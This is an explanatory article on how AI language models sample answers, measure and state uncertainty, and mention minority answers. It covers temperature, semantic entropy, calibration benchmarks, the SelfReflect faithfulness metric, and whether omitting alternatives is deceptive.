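# How AI systems should present uncertain and minority answers

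## What it means for a model to be uncertain between answers

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and the software usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Often one answer is clearly the most likely, but others still have some probability. The reply can then give only the most likely answer, qualify it, or mention the others.

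Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year a building was completed and gets one reply. A researcher then asks the same model the same question 100 times, each time in a new conversation. The model answers 1887 in 72 of the replies, 1889 in 19, and something else in 9. A model's *answer distribution* is the set of answers it could give to a question, each with its probability. Here 1887 is the *dominant answer*, the one with the highest probability, and 1889 is a *minority answer*, one with a lower but not negligible probability.

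### From scores to answers

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a reply has a 50% chance of opening with "It dates from" and then an 80% chance of continuing with "1887", that exact reply has a probability of 40%. Other wordings that end in 1887 bring the total for that answer to 72%.

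*Sampling* means drawing an answer at random from the distribution. Because of sampling, two people who each ask about the building once will get different answers about 44% of the time, given the shares above.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* before applying the softmax, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sets out. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is again 1. At *T* = 1 the distribution stays as the model learned it. At *T* = 0.5, if the nine stray replies count as one option, 1887 climbs from 72% to 92% and 1889 shrinks to 6%. At *T* = 2 they stand at 54% and 28%. At *T* = 0 the top option always wins, and the minority answer disappears from view although nothing in the model has changed. (Temperature really acts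 on tokens, so these figures are exact only if the whole choice comes down to one token for the year.)

Higher temperatures reduce accuracy, at least on facts a model can already produce. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) ran questions that models had already answered correctly ten times at each temperature setting, and found that accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and dataset. Selecting questions this way accounts for some of the drop.

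Developers cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers. AWS's model card for another Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset. Developers can't reduce the randomness of such models to see the most likely answer, so they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers.

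Estimating probabilities by counting sampled answers has a margin of error. If 72 of 100 samples give the same answer, its underlying probability could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 63% to 81%. An answer with a probability of 1% will not appear in about 37% of such experiments. Estimates of how widely a model's answers spread therefore tend to be too low. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of sampling methods, notes this bias in the common approximations.

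### Counting meanings rather than wordings

"1887", "It dates from 1887" and "The year was 1887" are different strings that give the same answer, so counting answers requires grouping the replies by meaning first. The usual rule for this comes from logic. Two replies share a meaning when, given the question, each entails the other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.

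*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) turned the rule into a procedure. It samples ten replies per question and sorts them into groups one at a time. A reply joins an existing group if a second language model judges that it and a member of that group entail each other; otherwise it starts a new group. When token probabilities are not available, each group's share of the replies estimates that answer's probability, as with the 72, 19 and 9 for the building. The procedure then combines the shares into one number, the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share. It is 0 when all replies agree and rises as they spread across groups. For the building, with the strays counted as one group, it is about 0.77 in natural logarithms, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split.

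Dates show how much judgement it takes to group answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model in the same study sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the procedure put the replies in separate groups and scored the model as uncertain even though they were compatible. The answer "the late 1880s" would cause the same problem for the building, since 1887 and 1889 each entail that answer but it entails neither of them. The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, makes a model look more certain than it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both mistakes and cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate on short factual questions. That is good enough for years and names, but it is less clear how to handle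 a reply such as "probably 1887". The procedure must either count it as a full vote for 1887, which ignores the doubt, or treat it as a separate answer.

### Three meanings of "less probable"

Someone who calls 1889 the less probable year could mean that fewer of the model's samples give it, that evidence such as building permits and newspaper reports of the opening supports it less, or that fewer historians believe it. Any two of these measures can rank the years differently.

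The share of a model's samples that give an answer can differ from the probability that the evidence warrants for it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads, say, 60% of the time. A model that scores a point for each correct prediction does best by answering "heads" every time, so all of its samples are heads even though the right probability is still 60%. The paper's argument rests on how developers train chatbots. The first stage of training fits the model to the distribution of text, but later stages reward individual replies, and the best policy under such a reward is to put all the probability on the best reply. A model trained that way could answer "1887" in all 100 of 100 samples when the evidence warrants only 72%. On this view, it is a category error to complain, as people often do, that models' output probabilities are overconfident,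 because those probabilities were never estimates of being right. The paper concludes that if a user wants the odds, the model should report them in words or numbers.

Many researchers nonetheless treat the share of samples that give an answer as the model's confidence in it. Some evidence supports this, since models tend to be wrong more often when their sampled answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues measured this variation as semantic entropy. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, they found that it ranked a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

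Agreement between a model's samples is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated, in substance, in all of 15 further samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 46% of the time when they did not, which is slightly worse than chance. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied, but the repeated errors stayed as common or increased.

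Step-by-step reasoning before the answer, now the default in Claude Opus 5, seems to make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models and changed nothing else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability for the smaller model rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall, but when such a model does err, repeating the question is more likely to return the same mistake. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude more generally that measures of this kind show whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. That seems true by definition, but it understates how often consistent answers are also correct.

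The share of people who hold a view can differ from the probability that the evidence supports. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% held that the Earth is round, 10% held that it is flat, and 10% were unsure, but the evidence puts the chance of a flat Earth well below 10%. A *minority view* is a position held by a smaller share of experts or of the public, whatever probability the model gives it. A model whose samples matched the survey would also mislead users by asserting, in one conversation out of ten and with no sign of doubt, that the Earth is flat.

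The share of a model's samples that give an answer can differ from the share of people who would give it, because the model learns from text, and what people write is a skewed record of what they believe. For example, nearly everyone would say that bananas are yellow, but writers seldom mention it because it is so obvious. They are more likely to mention a banana's color when it is green. According to earlier work that Wagner and Abend cite, language models therefore tend to describe bananas as green.

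### Where the doubt comes from

The split of 72, 19 and 9 does not show what caused it. Statisticians traditionally distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the task or the data, so more knowledge of the same kind does not remove it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) argues that this division is too crude for language models and that uncertainty should be classified by its source instead. Four sources matter most for deciding what to tell a user.

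**Missing knowledge** is the plainest cause. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a neighbouring one, G12D. A model may be uncertain about the building's date for a similar reason, if its training text rarely mentions the building or if two guidebooks disagree. However, the share of replies that give an answer need not match the share of sources that contain it, so 19 replies in 100 for 1889 don't show that 19% of the sources give that year. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. Copying these frequencies would have produced an even split, but the models gave the correct solution more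 weight, even when the false one followed a rule they could learn.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can be sure of the answer and still give several valid replies when the question is **ambiguous**. For example, if builders finished a structure in 1887 and it opened in 1889, "completion" could refer to either event. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests for this by sampling answers under different clarifications of the same question and comparing them with the pooled set. If every reply is 1887 when the question specifies the structure and 1889 when it specifies the opening, the uncertainty came from the wording.

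**Outdated information** is harder to spot because it may leave no trace in the samples. Claude Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to its model card. If an archivist corrected the building's date in July 2026, the model could give the old year 100 times out of 100 and appear certain, unless it searched the web first.

Finally, the **outcome may not be settled yet**. If the user had asked when a building still under construction will be ready, no archive would contain the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the extreme case of a fair coin toss, where no further information improves on 50%. News of a strike or a bankruptcy would change the odds for a construction date, but some doubt remains until the work ends.

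These sources of uncertainty call for different remedies: searching, asking the user, checking the date, or forecasting. Repeated sampling mixes the sources together, so *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, classes variation between samples as mixed uncertainty.

### Calibration

When a model attaches a number to its answer, the standard test of that number is *calibration*, or how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims a calibrated model makes at 70% confidence are true. The invented record below covers 340 answers.

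| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

This model is calibrated at 50% and at 70% but overconfident at 90%, where a user who took the figure at face value would expect 20 errors and find 50. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, not of a single one. If the model answers 1887 with 70% confidence and the correct year is 1889, the error doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated, because 30% of such claims should be wrong.

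A model can also be calibrated without being informative. If it is right on 60% of all questions, it could attach "60%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also differs from *faithfulness*, which is how closely the model's stated uncertainty matches its own answer distribution. In the building case, "about 72%" would faithfully report the samples even if claims of that kind were true only half the time.

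### The forms a reply can take

For the building, the model has at least six kinds of reply open to it.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat answer | "1887." |
| Hedged answer | "I think it was 1887, but I'm not certain." |
| Percentage | "1887, with about 70% confidence." |
| Several answers | "Most likely 1887, possibly 1889." |
| Broader answer | "The late 1880s." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |

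A *hedge* is any wording that signals less than full confidence, such as "I think" or "it may be". It doesn't change the answer. The flat and hedged replies both name 1887, so a grader who looked only at the year would mark them the same. The broader answer is less precise but safer, and is compatible with at least 91 of the 100 replies. A model that abstains can also ask the user a question ("Do you mean the structure or the opening?"). These forms can be combined, as in a list of years with a percentage for each. It should also be clear what a percentage refers to. The "72%" describes the model's samples, and whether it is also a fair estimate of the chance that the building dates from 1887 depends on the model's record with similar claims.

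## Whether a stated confidence matches the facts and the model's own answers

When a chatbot replies "1887, with about 70% confidence", a researcher can test the 70% for calibration by comparing it with the facts, or for faithfulness by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same question.

A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its own answers without being calibrated to the facts, and vice versa. If 72% of its samples agree and it says "72%", but such answers are right only half the time, it is faithful but overconfident by 22 points. If it says "60%" for every question and gets 60% of them right, it is calibrated, but it isn't faithful if it always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

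Users deciding whether to rely on the year need calibration. Faithfulness is more useful for finding out what else the model might have said. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can check it on a single question without knowing the right answer, while testing calibration requires many questions and their correct answers.

### Stated confidence and the facts

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered test of 11 models, the newest from mid-2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and school reading passages. Psychologists described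 the same "hard-easy effect" in people in 1977, and the simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, accuracy falls more than confidence when questions get harder and rises more when they get easier.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess will fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The test calculates the real probability from American life tables by multiplying the chance of living to each age in the window by the chance of dying at that age, then adding the products. For the one-year window, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%.

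On LifeEval, the confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, matched their accuracy much better than that of ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models had an average stated confidence of 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the six chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The two groups were about equally accurate, so nearly all of the difference came from their stated confidence. The worst case was Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, with a stated confidence of 79.8% for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right.

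ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, fiddly arithmetic, the exact wording of passages in famous books, and facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score, which takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it and averages over the questions. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly says "25%" can expect 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

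Five of the 15 models did worse than this random guesser, though several of them were reasonably accurate. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied with the volunteer partly because it got more questions right. The volunteer got 70.5% right. Giving 70.5% as the confidence for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.21, so the volunteer must have been good at telling known answers from guesses. Gemini got 82.7% right and would have scored 0.14 by giving that figure every time, so its actual confidence ratings improved on the flat strategy by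 much less.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in this test, and the better models tended to give 25% as their confidence on the unknowable questions while choosing the right option far more often than that. Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning improved the score only up to a point. The lowest reasoning setting scored 0.141, the standard setting 0.117 and the highest 0.121, where lower is better. Newer models were not always better calibrated, as shown by Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the study.

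Models from late 2026 have been tested on a related skill, declining to answer. The AA-Omniscience test measures factual recall and deducts points for wrong guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to the *All evaluations* page of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, but as in ConfidenceBench, the most accurate model does not rank first when errors are penalized.

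A model's average confidence can also look reasonable when its confidence in a particular answer is no guide to whether that answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models judge the age of writers. In five of them, stated confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or was higher for the wrong ones. Average confidence differed between the models by large and stable amounts, so a user who saw "90%" on this task would have learned something about which model had replied but almost nothing about whether the reply was right. The task is narrow and unusual, however, and in ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6's more confident answers were clearly more often right.

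Small models also do badly on easier tasks. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. The spread of the token probabilities, which a researcher can measure while the model writes a single answer, distinguishes right answers from wrong ones considerably better than the stated confidence does.

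Why the spoken number is so poor remains partly open. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes large effects of prompt wording and treats each stated figure as one noisy observation. It also cites work that blames overconfidence partly on models producing a confidence that barely depends on the answer they have just given. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity carries an estimate of its accuracy that the stated number fails to match. Adjusting that activity so that the number follows the estimate brought calibration error down substantially. At least some of the information exists inside the model, then, without reaching the user. (The "faithfulness" in that title refers to the internal estimate, not to the distribution of sampled answers.)

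### Measuring faithfulness to the answer distribution

A reply such as "most likely 1887, possibly 1889" covers several answers instead of giving a percentage for one, so grading it means comparing a sentence with a distribution of answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) devised a way to do this in *SelfReflect*.

They begin by defining an ideal summary. Take a set of sampled answers *A*, a summary *S* of them, and one further answer *B* from the same model. The summary is ideal if

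*I*(*A*; *B*) = *I*(*S*; *B*),

where *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Someone who has read only the summary can then predict the next answer as well as someone who has read all the samples. "1887" alone fails for the building, because it gives no warning of 1889. "1887 or 1912" fails as well if the model never answers 1912, and "1887 or 1889, equally likely" gets the odds wrong.

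Predicting whole answers is unwieldy, so Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it is enough to predict single words. If the summary and the samples lead to the same prediction for every hidden word in a further answer, given the rest of that answer, the summary is ideal. The metric turns this into a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Draw 50 answers to the question from the model.
2. Draw one more answer and hide a word in it.
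3. Show a second model, the judge, the question, the summary and the rest of the answer, and record the probability it gives each word that could fill the gap.
4. Do the same with the 50 answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

In symbols, the score is the average of

*W*₁[ *J*(*w* | *q*, *s*, *r*), *J*(*w* | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*₅₀, *r*) ].

Here *J* is the judge's prediction for the hidden word *w*, *q* is the question, *s* the summary, *r* the rest of the further answer, and *a*₁ to *a*₅₀ are the samples. *W*₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one prediction into the other. A score of 0 means the judge makes the same prediction either way.

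The paper illustrates this with the question of who the first Australian prime minister was, where the judge predicts the word after "Edmund". Given a summary that puts 70% on Barton, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28%, while given the samples, it gives them 78% and 18%. If any two different words count as one unit apart, about a tenth of the probability has to move to make the two predictions match, so this gap contributes roughly 0.1. (The real calculation first flattens the judge's predictions, because judges tend to put too much weight on a single word.) The test repeats this for every word except fillers such as "the" in 50 further answers per question, using 1,000 questions from each of three trivia and fact-finding datasets. The judge is Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

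Before relying on the metric, Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether it distinguished better summaries from worse ones. They compared it with a common alternative, asking a language model to rate how well the summary fits the samples. The table shows the share of pairs in which each method gave the better summary the better score.

| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect | Language model's rating |
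|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the samples | Key facts altered | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Complete | Accurate, but some possibilities and details missing | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| Alternatives, with their likelihood in words | Majority answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% |
| Alternatives, with their likelihood in words | Alternatives joined by "or" | 72.8% | 34.6% |
| Alternatives, with percentages | Alternatives joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% |

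The third row bears most directly on what a chatbot should say. The rating method rated the summary with alternatives higher in only about a fifth of the pairs, so a developer who relied on such ratings could easily reward replies that leave the alternatives out. In the last two rows, SelfReflect ranks summaries that also give the odds above those that don't, though less reliably. On 200 trivia questions, its agreement with the majority of five human raters was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 among the raters themselves. However, the rating method ranked individual summaries slightly more accurately on multiple-choice questions with exact percentages.

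SelfReflect does not measure whether any of the answers is true or how long the reply is. A reply containing all 50 samples would probably score very well but be useless to read. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend reporting length next to the score.

### What models list when a prompt asks for alternatives

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 open models on the same three datasets. The baseline was the greedy answer, which is produced by taking the most likely token at each step and mentions no alternatives. They compared this with a prompt asking for a summary of all possible answers, a prompt asking the model to reason about the possibilities before summarising them, and a procedure that drew 10 or 20 samples and gave them back to the same model to summarise. Scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000, illustrate the results (lower is better).

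| Model | Greedy answer | Asked for possibilities | Reasoning, then possibilities | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to describe its own uncertainty generally gave a less faithful picture than the baseline, a flat answer that ignored the uncertainty. When the 16 ordinary chat models reasoned first, only three beat the baseline, each by about 2 points, and two fell 20 points below it. Four models trained specially for reasoning did no better. Sampling answers first and then summarising them beat the baseline for nearly every model.

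The differences look small partly because the greedy answer is hard to improve on. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, and in those cases that answer is already the best possible summary. For comparison, human summaries of the samples scored 90 on one subset of questions, and the model's scored 88. Sampling also takes less time than one might expect. A summary of 20 samples took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer.

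When Qwen2.5 72B's samples all agreed, its summary still listed alternatives about two thirds of the time, compared with about 85% when the samples disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues call the listing of alternatives nearly independent of whether the samples disagreed. That is a little strong, but a user could infer very little from a reply's mention of a second possibility. For example, when asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten samples, yet its summary added that 1986 was possible.

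Even when the model was right to offer alternatives, it could name the wrong ones. For the founding date of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, ten samples gave ten different dates between 1616 and 1886. The summary gave two dates in 1679, a year that appears in none of the samples. This looks like an honest hedge, but it suggests the date is uncertain by a few weeks, when the samples span more than two centuries.

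Training did not fix this. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on 10,000 of the good summaries, those written from samples, so that it would produce them directly. After 20 passes through the data, its score improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions but only from 94 to 93 on new questions from the same dataset. On a different dataset it got worse, from 95 to 98. A training method that rewards such summaries over single answers made all three scores worse. The model seems to have memorised particular summaries without learning how to describe its own distribution. *Distilling Self-Consistency* reports a similar result for a narrower goal, teaching the small model Gemma 3 4B to state how far its own samples agree. The preregistered attempt failed, though a version devised afterwards did better.

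The models that failed were open models from 2024 and 2025, and larger, newer models may do better without help. But developers can already use sampling to produce a faithful reply, provided that the samples are informative.

### Why samples can agree too much

Recent work gives reason to doubt that a model's stated probabilities always match its own answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When asked in a single call to write out the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of the calls.

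Raising the temperature does not help much. For some targets, the top option's score exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14, which makes it over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 14 / ln(70/30), or nearly 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Seven other wordings of the request, including step-by-step reasoning, did little better.

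Survey questions are a harder test than describing a distribution given in the instructions, because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys in the character of various respondents, then compared the combined replies with the real survey results. They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. The error was 0.46 for the combined replies and 0.22 when the model directly stated what percentage of Americans would choose each option.

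Much of the concentration comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after it, using five target distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. In OLMo 2, whose developers published every intermediate version, the error grew at each stage of this training, from 0.236 to 0.442. A model related to Qwen2.5 that had trained on much more text, but without instructions, showed no such rise. When Jang and colleagues applied only a fraction of the weight changes from instruction tuning, the error grew with the fraction, so an incidental difference between the models is unlikely to explain the rise.

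Jang and colleagues exclude facts from their study, so none of this directly shows what happens with them. It does fit Wagner and Abend's argument that training on rewards pushes a model to put all its probability on the best reply. If the same holds for facts, a model could answer 1887 in every sample and still be able to report, when asked, that sources disagree about the year.

Written distributions have their own problems, so developers should not rely on them and ignore the samples. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models how a given group would answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They compared the percentages that each model wrote out with the probabilities it gave the option letters when answering directly. On 37% of the questions, the two methods gave different most likely answers. For the building, the equivalent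 would be a model that writes "1889: 60%, 1887: 40%" but answers 1887 whenever it is asked for the year.

Liu and colleagues found that the written percentages came closer to real opinion overall, mainly because they were more spread out. On a measure of spread, human answers averaged 0.77, the written percentages between 0.83 and 0.87, and the letter probabilities from the models' direct answers between 0.17 and 0.51. The direct answers were therefore too concentrated, and the written percentages slightly too flat. One model's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in almost any other of the 66 countries and regions surveyed, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents were divided almost evenly between the options, so a flat answer scored well even without knowledge of opinion there.

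Different models also often give the same answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, and in one more prompt to pick any word at all, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words. In 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. In 18 of the 20 categories compared, the models' answers were more concentrated than those of people who had done a similar task.

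Word frequency in the training text doesn't explain this. The models' favourite was the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 prompts. If models had drawn from those answers in proportion to each word's frequency in text, the favourite would have averaged 12% of the replies, but it averaged 63%. Parikh traced most of the shift towards shared favourites to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and found that later stages added little. Jang and colleagues saw a continued rise in the later stages, but they measured how badly a model follows a target distribution rather than how closely it resembles other models.

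Models also converge on second choices. When a model's choice of condiment wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. This agreement is harmless because any condiment is a valid answer. On factual questions, it could mislead a user who asks a second chatbot the same question and takes the matching reply as independent confirmation, when both models have only learned the same tendency.

### Reading a share of samples as a probability

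The figure of 72% for 1887 therefore describes a particular model under particular conditions, including the output format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) reports a companion experiment that repeated 31 of the prompts but asked for replies in JSON, a machine-readable format. The share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat and always named it in JSON. The evidence about trees and colours is the same in either format, so an answer's share cannot be a direct measure of that evidence. A developer who measures agreement in JSON and then shows users a chat reply may be reporting the uncertainty of a different distribution.

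Concentration mostly makes the shares overstate the evidence for the most common answer. Tan and colleagues found errors repeated in every sample, which was already a reason to discount full agreement. Instruction tuning adds another, because it can produce agreement whether the evidence is strong or weak.

A developer can still turn shares into usable probabilities by checking them against the facts. The developer collects questions with known answers, samples the model many times on each, groups the questions by the most common answer's share of the samples, and counts how often that answer is right in each group. If it is right in 58% of the cases where its share is between 65% and 80%, "about 58%" is the better figure to give for 1887. The reply is then calibrated but no longer matches the model's samples. It may need to give both numbers, or clearly choose one, if the user wants both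 the odds and an account of what the model tends to answer.

This correction works well only if the test questions resemble the user's question, and it can't add information that the samples lack. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample for half of the test questions, and 80% of those answers are right. Every unanimous answer should then have a stated confidence of 80%, but the samples don't show which 20% are wrong.

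### How often the right answer is a minority answer

Listing alternatives can help with an error only if the right answer is among them, as it sometimes is. One question in Kirchhof and colleagues' test was which main road passes through both Preston and Harrogate, in the north of England. Seven of ten samples from Qwen2.5 72B gave the A65 and three gave the A59, which is correct. When asked to reason about the possibilities and summarise them, the model replied that no single road passes through both. Another question was which company announced in 2002 that it would move production from Malmesbury in England to Malaysia. A summary of 50 samples put Smiths Aerospace first and mentioned Dyson, the right answer, further down.

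Kirchhof and colleagues did not report how often the correct answer appeared in the samples without being the most common one, but one of their comparisons comes close. They tested Qwen2.5 72B on real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset and had a language model judge whether each reply contained the true answer. The greedy answer contained it for 71.3% of the questions, and the summary of samples for 76.0%. The net gain of 4.7 points equals about a sixth of the questions that the greedy answer missed.

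Some of that gain may come from naming more candidate answers. Summaries written after reasoning, which were not faithful to the samples, contained the true answer 74.1% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the summary of samples did not contain the true answer, so rewording that summary would not have revealed it.

The share probably depends a good deal on the questions. The same model's samples disagreed on 16% of the questions in TriviaQA (ordinary quiz questions), 44% in Natural Questions, and 78% in SimpleQA (short factual questions that models find hard). There is no minority answer to mention when the samples all agree. When they give ten different dates, as they did for Valdivia, the right one may be among them but have no more support than the other nine.

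## When leaving out or stressing an alternative is dishonest

If a chatbot replies "1887" and the building does date from 1887, the user has learned something true. Some people would still call the reply deceptive, because 28 of the model's 100 replies give another year and the user hears nothing about them. The argument has four steps:

1. A person who flatly asserts something conveys that they know it, or are nearly certain of it.
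2. The model neither knows that the building dates from 1887 nor is nearly certain of it.
3. The user will therefore form a false belief about how confident the model is.
4. The model could have foreseen this.

The false belief is about the model rather than the building, so the argument applies whether or not 1887 is correct. Philosophers have paid most attention to the first step, which they debated long before chatbots existed.

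### What a flat assertion conveys

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defended the strict rule that you must assert something only if you know it. Ordinary conversation offers some support for this. People respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", which would be an odd question if the speaker had not claimed to know. "It dates from 1887, but I don't know that it does" sounds like a contradiction, although both halves could be true.

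Suppose a woman holds one of a million tickets in a lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody she knows has heard the result. A friend tells her, "Your ticket lost." The friend is almost certainly right. But if the woman finds out that the friend was only going by the odds, she can fairly complain, because she took the remark to mean that the friend had seen the result.

On this view, no probability short of 100% is enough by itself. A model that gave 1887 in 99 of 100 replies would break the rule by stating the date flatly, which seems absurd for a system that gets all its answers from probabilities. However, the lottery case depends on the source of the confidence as well as its level. If the friend had read in the newspaper that the ticket lost, a flat "Your ticket lost" would be fine, even though newspapers misprint results more often than once in a million. Similarly, a chatbot that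 is 95% confident because it has just found 1887 in the city archive's catalogue might be entitled to give a flat answer, while one that is 99% confident only because its samples agree might not be. It isn't obvious whether recalling a fact from training is more like reading the newspaper or counting tickets. It may depend on whether the model learned the date from hundreds of documents or is guessing from the style of the building.

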